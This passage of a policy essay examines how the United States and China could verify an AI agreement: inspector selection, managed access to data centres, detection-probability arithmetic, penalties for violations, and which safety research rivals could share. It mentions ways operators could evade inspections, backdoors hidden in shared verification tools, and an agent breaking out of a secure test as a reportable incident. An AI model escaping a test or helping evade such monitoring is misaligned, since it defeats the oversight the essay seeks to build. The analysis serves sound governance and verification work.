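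The incident channel also lacks public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without a definition of a serious incident, a lack of alerts could mean that no incident has occurred or that nobody has reported one. Blank entries for military personnel in Antarctica are ambiguous in the same way.

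Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen reports that neither side has explained how the promise will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only partly verifiable after five years of effort. By contrast, the governments could feasibly share knowledge about AI risks now if each can tolerate the danger that the other will misuse it.

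The dispute over chips makes even an inventory politically difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. A register with serial numbers could show Washington which chips had reached China despite its controls, which would give Beijing a reason to omit them. Baker and colleagues offer a possible incentive to include them, since reliable checks on how buyers use chips could let the United States replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules.

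Negotiators could borrow from Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which let governments accept inspectors without conceding anything about territory. Inferring from that precedent, an AI agreement could say that declaring a chip in a register neither admits nor excuses a breach of export controls, and that neither government may use the register to punish the chip's owner or supplier.

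## Choosing inspectors, notice and access for an AI agreement

Once two governments have agreed what to limit, they must decide who will inspect, how much notice inspectors must give and what they may examine. Some of the Antarctic Treaty's rules on these points would also work at a data centre. The verdicts in the table are inferences from the polar record and the AI proposals, not any author's published view.

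| Antarctic feature | Verdict for AI | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Each state decides alone to inspect | Usable with changes | Both sides approve a list of inspectors in advance |
| Observers may arrive at any time | Usable with changes | A short fixed notice, with the site under watch until they enter |
| Observers may look at everything | Unsuitable where secret or commercial work goes on | Agreed limits on what they see and record |
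| Declarations give inspectors a baseline | Usable | Frequent updates and no blank entries |
| Reports go to every party and the public | Usable with changes | Governments publish results but keep technical details private |
| Inspections are routine and include friends | Usable | A random draw picks most sites |

### Who should inspect

The right to inspect without the rival's consent is the Antarctic feature most worth copying. An Antarctic host also cannot reject individual observers, but a government opening a data centre would worry that some were spies or had ties to a competing laboratory. If it could turn anyone away on the day, it could block the visit. Both governments could instead approve a long list of inspectors in advance, and the visiting side could choose freely from that list.

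Past practice suggests that an agreement between two states would start with national inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In two-party agreements, the parties check each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements with more members, the parties check each other under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty run 26 per cent, and existing outside bodies run the other 21 per cent. The team was one of more than 20 that spent two days in April 2026 analysing a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The centre's *AMC Data* presents some of the teams' work.

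In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Leklem and Maheshwari use the same 99 mechanisms but count 33 treaties. They say the pattern arises because two states can manage to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate.

The pattern is different for challenge inspections, which a government requests because it suspects a particular breach. International bodies run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an inspector's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. A simpler possible explanation is that treaties with many members tend to create a central body, and members may then give it the challenge inspections along with everything else.

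These counts describe what treaties provide for, so a mechanism that caught a violation counts the same as one that nobody ever used. A treaty with ten mechanisms also has ten times the weight of a treaty with one. The counts leave out failed negotiations, such as the 1963 talks on underground tests, because they produced no treaty. Thirteen challenge provisions are also too few to support a general rule. Another team from the same event, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), scored 31 agreements on six features, including inspectors' independence and whether inspections start automatically. Their tool, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, lets users change the weight of each feature. The score measures design on paper and depends partly on what the user thinks is important.

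*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the better source of evidence about results, because it reviews how nuclear agreements performed. The strongest systems had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. International staff ran the inspections that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, while American and Soviet or Russian officials inspected each other's missiles. Both types of inspector therefore have a good record, although undiscovered violations would not appear in it.

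The IAEA's earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared sites because it concentrated on those that governments had declared. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. An AI agreement that sent inspectors only to declared data centres would have the same weakness, however good the inspectors were.

National teams have an advantage because their own government believes them and can share its intelligence with them. But the host can dismiss their findings as propaganda.

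An international body's findings are harder to dismiss, and one staff can serve many members. But recruiting that staff would be difficult. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. AI methods change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need constant retraining and new procedures.

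Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections, while the United States and China would each keep a separate verification effort. Each government could therefore check the body's findings against its own, but two of the draft's rules conflict. Inspectors on a challenge visit may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, yet the technical body must give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A Chinese company that showed its training code to the technical body would have to assume that the US government might see it too.

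The teams that used the Swedish database disagree about where to start. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. Leklem and Maheshwari think bilateral arrangements will not be enough and want a new organisation, modelled mainly on the OPCW. The better starting point depends on how many countries can carry out the restricted training runs. While those countries are mainly the United States and China, national teams would be quicker to set up, with a small joint staff to maintain the monitoring equipment and keep the records. Nuclear history is also a reason to start modestly. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had weaker predecessors, and that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the more important long-range ones.

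### Notice and access at a working data centre

The complete freedom of access that inspectors have in Antarctica would expose commercial and military secrets at a mixed-use data centre, so few governments would grant it for long. The alternative is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The US Navy wanted something similar in 1961, when it worried about classified papers on its Antarctic ships.

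Inspectors can check a secret factory without free access to it, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty. Leklem and Maheshwari write that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked because a missile is too large to be taken out of a plant unnoticed.

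*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes the same method for data centres, with both sides watching the entrances through which AI chips and other equipment pass. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if the two governments monitored them jointly, and according to the survey this could be ready in under two years. Cameras inside would point at the chips to show whether anyone had added, removed or altered them. However, a finished model can leave over a network cable. Monitoring the entrances therefore helps to enforce a limit on chips but does little to enforce a limit on what they compute.

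Inspectors have to go inside for that, and the draft treaty's rule for challenge inspections is a reasonable starting point. The host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, the other side may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. In a day, the operator could not remove thousands of chips unseen but could easily stop a forbidden job and start a permitted one. The agreement should therefore also forbid the operator to delete logs or touch the monitoring devices after notice arrives. That last rule is an inference from the draft, which does not contain it.

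At a mixed site, inspectors could bring the chip register and a floor plan that the host has declared. They would pick racks at random and compare serial numbers, cables and seals with the register. The operator could cover screens and move other customers' work off the chosen machines. If a room is too secret to enter, the operator would have to offer other evidence, such as a power reading showing that the room could not hold a large cluster. Any software test would run on equipment that both governments have checked. Baker and colleagues point out that such a test could report only "yes" or "no" on compliance, which reveals the least information, and could give more detail if the first answer left doubts.

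Daley adds that the host, for its own protection, should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. In practice, the inspectors would leave their own phones and laptops outside, and the host would get a copy of every file they took away. Since inspectors will remember what they read, machines should do most of the software comparison.

Governments might reject even this, but the record of nuclear inspection is the best evidence that they need not. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states accepted inspectors close to sensitive work. He concludes that secrecy would be no worse a problem for AI, provided that engineers first develop private and secure ways to inspect chips. That condition is demanding because a rival that copies an AI model has the model itself, whereas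 nuclear inspectors mostly counted and measured objects, which did not give them the weapons.

### Declarations, reports and routine

The Antarctic practice of declaring first and inspecting afterwards suits AI well. But by visiting a declared data centre, inspectors can confirm only that centre's entry in the declaration, so they also need the right to visit undeclared sites.

How much governments must declare depends on the rule. Under a cap on the computing power each country owns, governments would declare their chips and search for hidden ones, but nobody would have to check what the chips were doing. A cap on training runs would also require records of how the chips are used. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that operators of the largest data centres submit anonymised usage reports and that inspectors check these against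 what they find. Inspectors would also confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips.

Publishing inspection reports, as the Antarctic parties do, would let other countries and the public see whether an AI agreement was working. A full report on a data centre visit would reveal too much, so the two governments could publish the date, the site's code number, the rule the team checked and the result, and keep the measurements confidential. The 1991 environmental protocol already lets an inspected state comment before a report circulates. The same step would let an AI company ask for a trade secret to be removed, though it should not be able to remove the result.

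American teams in Antarctica made inspection look ordinary by visiting allies' stations as well as rivals'. Two governments that inspect only each other cannot do this, but they can pick most sites at random from the register, so that a visit does not imply an accusation. Random selection also keeps inspectors from visiting only convenient places, a habit that has left some Antarctic stations uninspected for decades.

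Random selection cannot respond to a specific suspicion, and governments are reluctant to voice one. Leklem and Maheshwari write that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when the violator had a powerful friend. They propose that an unusual reading from the monitoring network should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The idea is good, but the threshold would be hard to set. If ordinary maintenance triggered a visit every week, inspectors would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, but a threshold high enough to prevent this might let a careful violator stay below it.

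### How many visits would be enough

Occasional visits would be less likely to detect a forbidden training run, which might last three months, than a secret base in Antarctica, which would exist for years. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that inspectors visit a site at random, on average λ times a year, and that the timing of one visit gives no clue to the next. A violation lasts T years. The expected number of visits during the violation is λT. Dividing that period into many short intervals, each with the same tiny chance of a visit, gives a probability of e^(−λT) that no visit happens in any of them, where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit is therefore

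1 − e^(−λT).

At one visit a decade, λ is 0.1. For a base that exists for five years, λT is 0.5 and the chance of a visit is 39 per cent, which a government planning such a base would have to take seriously. For a training run of 100 days, T is 0.274 years and the chance falls to 2.7 per cent. Even at one visit a year, it would be only 24 per cent.

To reach 90 per cent, λT has to be about 2.3. The table shows what this requires.

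| What a visit has to catch | Time available | Visits per site each year | Visits each year for fifty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret base | 5 years | 0.46 | 23 |
| Training run | 100 days | 8.4 | 420 |
| Training run, with 30 days left to respond | 70 days | 12 | 600 |
| Training run, if a visit has an even chance of recognising it | 100 days | 16.8 | 840 |
| Damage to a seal or sensor that stays visible | 2 years | 1.2 | 58 |

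By Leklem and Maheshwari's figures, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Inspectors would have to visit data centres several times as often to reach 8.4 visits per site.

Inspectors who arrive during the run must also recognise it. If they have an independent chance q of doing so on each visit, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−qλT). When q is one half, the number of visits has to double to keep the same chance of detection. When q is one in ten, fifty sites would need about 4,200 visits a year, more than the IAEA's worldwide programme.

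This version still overstates the chance of detection if the inspectors keep failing for the same reason. A forbidden run may look exactly like a permitted one from the aisle between the racks, in which case the tenth visit will miss it just as the first did. If inspectors could recognise only one type of run in ten, they would need a better instrument, because no number of visits would raise the chance of detection above 10 per cent.

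The formula also assumes that the site is on the list. At a hidden data centre, λ is zero, so the chance of detection by routine visits is also zero, however many visits the parties fund.

Regular visits would need fewer trips than random ones, since a team that came every 100 days would always arrive during a 100-day training run. But the operator would know the date of each visit, so it could save the unfinished model, run something harmless that day and resume training in the evening.

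Continuous monitoring therefore has to come first. A power meter or network tap that works every day covers a three-month run as well as a five-year one. Inspectors then visit mainly to confirm that the devices are genuine and that nobody has interfered with them. They have much longer to check this, because a broken seal or altered sensor may remain visible long after the run has ended. If the damage remained visible for two years, 58 visits a year to fifty sites would give a 90 per cent chance of visiting the affected site in that time. Discovering the damage late would not stop the run, so inspectors should arrive within a day if a device stops transmitting.

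Leklem and Maheshwari also recommend remote monitoring as the main layer of AI verification, with visits as a backstop. They base this on their finding that international inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of national ones. That association alone is weak evidence, since the IAEA may use cameras simply because it has so many sites. The short length of some training runs is a stronger reason to rely mainly on remote monitoring.

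The best monitoring devices are not ready. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would later allow the centres to switch back on. David disclaims expertise, but the reasoning holds, because inspectors can easily tell that a data centre is shut down, and a restart would show in its power use.

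Governments unwilling to shut anything down could station inspectors at the sites, as at Votkinsk. Thirty inspectors at each of fifty data centres would total 1,500, compared with roughly 100 at the OPCW. Covering only a handful of the largest sites might be affordable while engineers finish the devices.

### Responding to a violation

An Antarctic inspection usually ends in recommendations that the host may ignore. Rival states with an AI agreement would need to decide beforehand how to respond to a violation, because negotiating a response during a crisis could take longer than the training run. Daley points out that a system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

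Most findings will be ambiguous. A high power reading, for example, may come from a hidden job or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. The first is a request for clarification, which past arms control agreements handled through permanent commissions of experts. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors investigate that site more intensively. They may then ask for access that the agreement would normally rule out, such as reading some of the code. In an extreme case, they could require the operator to switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The last option is a partial penalty for conduct that remains suspicious, meant to stop a government from building up a serious violation through many small, deniable ones.

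ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported faster work on military crisis communications and a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September. That channel could carry the first request for clarification, but it would need a deadline for replies. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues propose an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, because AI developments spread so quickly. If opening the site took another day, a complaint could lead to a visit in about six days, plus however long the draft treaty's council took to approve the visit.

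The draft sets no limit on that time, and its voting rule is a bigger problem than the delay. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and a challenge inspection would need the consent of both. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres, much as Russia kept the *Palmer* off the fisheries blacklist. Other countries would have no such veto, but the treaty is mainly about these two. The suspected government would also have to approve the inspectors.

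The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out that treaty's main safeguard. Under Article IX of the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The council has 41 elected members, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), so blocking an inspection would take 31 votes. The paper also reports that Syria lost some of its rights under the convention after using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections, which shows that the organisation could act against a member, though in this case only after the weapons had killed people.

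With only two parties there is no neutral majority, but a challenge inspection could still go ahead by default unless both governments agreed to cancel it. To prevent harassment, the agreement could limit how many inspections each side may demand. The draft already has such a limit, 20 a year in any one country. A limit also gives each government a reason to save its inspections for serious suspicions.

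An expert panel could judge what the evidence shows, separately from any decision about how to respond. If it had equal numbers of American and Chinese members, it might divide evenly every time, as the neutral commission in Korea could. An odd number of members from other countries, whom both governments had accepted before any dispute arose, would break the tie. The panel would publish its conclusion and any dissent within a fixed period, perhaps ten days. The conclusion would not bind any government, but a government could cite it to answer an accusation based on weak evidence or to show that its rival had plainly cheated.

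A pause would keep the suspected run from finishing before the panel reported. It should begin when the accuser requests it, cover only the suspected cluster and end automatically unless the panel extends it. Idle chips cost a company a lot of money, so each side should have only a few requests a year and pay compensation for a groundless one. These rules, like the reversed default and the panel, are proposals inferred from the precedents, and nobody has tested them between nuclear-armed rivals.

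Each government could then choose its response from an agreed list. Daley suggests more intensive inspection or the suspension of reciprocal access to markets. Scher and colleagues would also authorise a state with credible evidence to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort. Their council would review the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against its own strike. Such attacks between nuclear powers would be extremely dangerous. Limited penalties that governments are willing to use are likely to deter more cheating than a threat of war that nobody believes.

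A host can always refuse to admit inspectors. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and no voting rule could have forced it to continue. The agreement can at least discourage refusal by defining it as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can already presume a violation when a state will not cooperate. If the host did not open the site within the 24 hours, the other government could apply the first penalty without proving what was inside.

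## Choosing AI safety research that rivals can share

Two governments that refuse each other's inspectors may still be willing to do research together. They can start before agreeing on any limits, and either can stop without breaking a treaty. But they have to choose projects that make AI safer without giving either side something it could use against the other.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It could help the rival catch up, which worries whichever government is ahead. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers may need to know the weak points of a country's computer networks to estimate what an AI hacker could do. It could also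 let a hostile participant cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A device that certifies how much compute a training run used | Engineers may learn about the rival's chips and security; a backdoor could let one side fake compliance |
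| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government or company may shape the standard to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner may misuse it to build harmful models, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack | Techniques that reveal a model's full ability may also improve it; the test material may be secret |

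Verification methods and protocols are the best suited to sharing between rivals. Verification research develops ways to check claims that someone has already made, and a method of proving how much compute a training run used doesn't help anyone train a better model. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know. Computing clusters and tests for dangerous abilities are less suitable, because a cluster can run almost anything and testing for a dangerous ability takes some knowledge of the danger.

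The ranking is a reasoned judgement about risk alone. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later work, so protocols may score well partly because they contain little that is new. Verification is also riskier than its high rank suggests, because developing a monitoring device for a chip can require detailed knowledge of that chip. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Daley would keep some tests within a jointly trusted panel, so that the results do not help anyone cheat. The partners could combine the two approaches by publishing the designs but keeping each newly found flaw private until engineers have fixed it.

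Some evaluation work is safe to share. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes published advice on running tests, including how to get a model to show its full ability. Its members evidently thought such general advice was safe to publish, though a specific technique might not be.

A whole research area is too broad a category for deciding what to share. During the International Geophysical Year, rival states exchanged weather readings but withheld seismic records, although both belonged to geophysics. AI researchers can likewise decide separately for each type of data.

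### The bodies that already exist

The network that gave that advice is the closest thing to an international laboratory for AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

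The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said the American institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and plan further guidance, particularly on testing AI agents.

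Experts from both rivals contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain launched it in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations could comment on the interim version and record their disagreement. That version was based only on published sources, so it could not include unpublished information held by companies and governments. The first full edition appeared in 2025 and the second in February 2026.

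By August 2026 the UN General Assembly had also set up its own scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. Before the panel existed, Pouget and colleagues advised the UN to let governments help write its reports, as they do on the UN climate panel, and to leave a faster yearly assessment to independent scientists. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but the climate panel typically takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, which is far too long for AI.

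The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is a list of research priorities that scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, drew up after a conference in Singapore. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It is useful for choosing topics, but it does not provide staff or a laboratory to do the research.

Unofficial dialogues bring Americans and Chinese together more regularly. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Participants can explore an idea before their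 governments have taken a position on it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety also bring together Western and Chinese academics, who have proposed verification research as a subject for cooperation.

American government testers belong to a technical network that does not include China. The forums that include both countries write reports or hold discussions, but none runs experiments in which official American and Chinese testers work on the same equipment. The network could invite Chinese experts to one project without making China a member. Singapore would be a plausible host because it has its own AI safety institute and has already brought researchers from both countries together. Both suggestions are inferences, and neither government has endorsed them.

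### Testing before a treaty

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar gap between discussion and experiment, and filled it with the Group of Scientific Experts. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the group on 22 July 1976 to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the group had to specify a monitoring system with a global network of seismic stations, links to deliver their data promptly, and centres to process it.

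Experts from more than 50 countries took part over the next two decades, meeting once or twice a year and working by consensus. In 1987 they agreed to hold a second large trial, in which countries would exchange and analyse both full recordings of ground movement and shorter sets of measurements taken from them. A 1991 report by the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts lists Americans, Soviets and Chinese among those who had presented national research. This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, which had kept its earthquake data secret during the International Geophysical Year.

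Governments could take part without promising to stop testing bombs. The experts could also practise on earthquakes, which occur everywhere and reveal nothing about anyone's weapons. AI has no natural equivalent, so a joint trial would need staged training runs, some declared and some hidden, for the devices to detect.

The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and its monitoring system used much of the group's work. AI researchers can't wait twenty years, but they may not need to. By the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor explosions as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and much of the later delay was political. An AI trial could be much quicker if both governments wanted the results.

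Unlike the seismologists, AI researchers are monitoring something that keeps changing. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, a threshold chosen at the start of a two-year trial will be nine times too high by the end. Daley therefore proposes short testing cycles that participants can revise, perhaps beginning with unofficial or separate national exercises. A cycle of about six months would be reasonable. The two teams should also be free to publish separate findings when they disagree, since requiring consensus could delay every cycle.

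### Three projects compared

The table applies the lessons of polar exchange and the four risks to three possible projects. Its entries are inferences, not the terms of any existing proposal.

| | Test bed for verification equipment | Exchange of incident reports | Evaluation of dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Device designs, artificial training runs, rates of detection and leakage | What happened, which safeguard failed, how to recognise a repeat | Test settings, scoring rules, results on harmless practice tasks |
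| Withheld | Commercial models and code, plans of working data centres | Model files, customers' names, details of an attack until there is a fix | Weapons-related questions and answers, secret techniques, unreleased models |
| Host | An institute in a third country | The planned US–China incident channel, with a copy of the archive in each country | Each country's own testers, with practice runs in a third country |
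| American gain | Evidence on whether devices can check Chinese declarations | Early warning of failures in Chinese models | A better idea of how well China tests its models |
| Chinese gain | A chance to look for hidden functions in American devices | Early warning of failures in American models | A better idea of how well the United States tests its models |
| Hazard to participants | Prosecution for sharing chip technology | Punishment for revealing an employer's failure | Accusations of spreading weapons knowledge |
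| If relations break | Identical equipment in each country keeps running the agreed tests | Urgent warnings continue in writing | Each side keeps using the shared method |

The test bed should come first, because without it neither government will know which monitoring devices to trust. It does not need the newest chips. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. A test bed of H200s and Chinese chips already on sale would reveal little that the other side could not learn by buying the chips. The partners could add newer chips later if the monitoring devices worked.

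Each team would try to hide training runs from the other's devices and to extract secrets from what the devices report. Daley wants such tests to use threats agreed in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. If a device catches 46 of 50 hidden runs, its observed detection rate is 92 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 per cent. The partners should publish both ends of that range, since supporters and opponents of an agreement could each quote only the end that suits them. The range would still cover only the methods of evasion that the testers thought of.

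The engineers would take the greatest personal risk. Academics who work with rivals often already have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their subject against export-control lists, but a security service may later disagree with the result. Aleksei Dudarev's case suggests that the engineers would therefore need written approval of what they may share and a promise that they won't be prosecuted for sharing it.

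Incident reports are easier to exchange, and both sides have an obvious interest in them. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers are in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet. But a report also shows what a model can do. A developer whose agent has broken out of a secure test would reveal an impressive ability along with an embarrassing failure, so governments might withhold the most important cases.

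Reporting in two stages would reduce this problem. Each side would first tell the other what to look for and how urgent the matter is, then send the technical explanation after a repair. The planned US–China channel could carry the first notice once the two governments have defined a serious incident. Bucknall and colleagues also propose specifying who receives which information. Each side could also file a monthly statement, writing "none" when it has nothing to report. Neither should expect equal numbers of reports, since one country may have more AI systems in use.

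Joint evaluation of dangerous abilities is the riskiest of the three. The planners of the International Geophysical Year treated raw readings as harmless and finished analyses as sensitive. For weapons-related tests, the reverse is closer to the truth, because one detailed question about growing a pathogen may be more dangerous than a model's overall score. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data on weapons and cyberattacks. A developer who wants a dangerous ability could also use the score on a shared test to measure progress.

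The partners should therefore share methods but not dangerous material. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also favour a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes access to American models. American and Chinese testers could begin by separately measuring how often the same downloadable model produces false or biased answers. If their results differed, they would learn that their methods disagree before anyone relied on those methods for something more serious.

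Even this exchange needs someone on each side with the authority to approve it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) warns that neither government has a structure that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. A testing institute that understands an exchange might be unable to approve it, and a security agency might block it without understanding it. Each delegation therefore needs people from both kinds of organization. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want senior officials to attend alongside technical experts.

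### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further and want the United States and China to create the world's best AI laboratory together. They think a race between the two could end in war, because a country that is falling behind might attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent. Giving up advanced AI would remove that danger, but both countries would also lose its benefits for science, medicine and the economy.

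Their alternative relies on a model being a file, so the leader could end the race at any moment by giving its rival a copy. A promise alone to do so would not be credible, because either government could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If the two governments jointly owned the world's best laboratory, each would automatically have the best model.

The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would pay the highest salaries, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. Its staff would train one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The governments would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model. With less fear of falling behind, the staff could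 take more time over safety.

The plan is attractive because it reduces the motive to cheat, which inspections leave in place. In one respect it would also survive a break between the two governments better than most joint projects, because each would already hold the latest model. But it works only if neither government secretly has a better laboratory, so the two would still have to search for hidden data centres, which is the hardest part of verifying an ordinary limit.

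The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of everyone else, and large joint projects are often slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, an international fusion project that pools the money and expertise of rival powers. It is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. The idea also has little political support. AsiaOne reported that, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

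A shared computing cluster for safety research would be a more realistic first step. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building verification tools into such a cluster, so the partners could test the tools while using the cluster for other work. If it were too small to train a leading model, neither government would risk much by taking part.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Opponents of cooperation can object that even narrow safety research may make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This can make the model safer, but it also makes it more useful. Evaluators also found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some models. Greater safety can also speed up AI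 development indirectly, by making a company more willing to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

The objection is stronger against some projects than others. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and they did not make the weapons more powerful. A power sensor used to check a data centre's declarations is similar.

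Before approving a joint project, the partners could ask whether a company that cared nothing about safety would still want the results. If so, the project probably improves capabilities as well. This test is inferred from the examples and would not settle every case. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is valuable to both careless and careful companies. Each government would have to decide whether the added safety from such work was worth making a rival more capable.

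### Research that belongs to companies

Polar scientists rarely had to choose which research was safe to share with rivals. Some of their data had military uses, but ice measurements hardly ever gave one country a decisive lead, so participants in the World Data Centers could tolerate unequal contributions for decades. An AI model or training method, however, may be useful to a rival as soon as the rival receives it. It therefore makes sense to tolerate unequal contributions of incident reports and test results, but not of models and training code.

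The polar comparison also fails on ownership. Governments run or fund most Antarctic stations and can order their staff to hand over data, whereas private companies do most of the leading AI research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many advanced models before release, but has no legal power to demand them and depends on the developers' goodwill. Companies are also wary of each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If a deal between two American companies can fall through over models that are already public, a deal between an American and a Chinese company over unreleased ones will be much harder.

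A government can start without the companies, because its own equipment, university researchers and downloadable models would be enough for the test bed and the practice evaluations. Incident reports depend on information the companies hold. Before Washington promises such reports to Beijing, it needs a law or contract requiring American developers to file them, and Beijing needs the same for Chinese developers.
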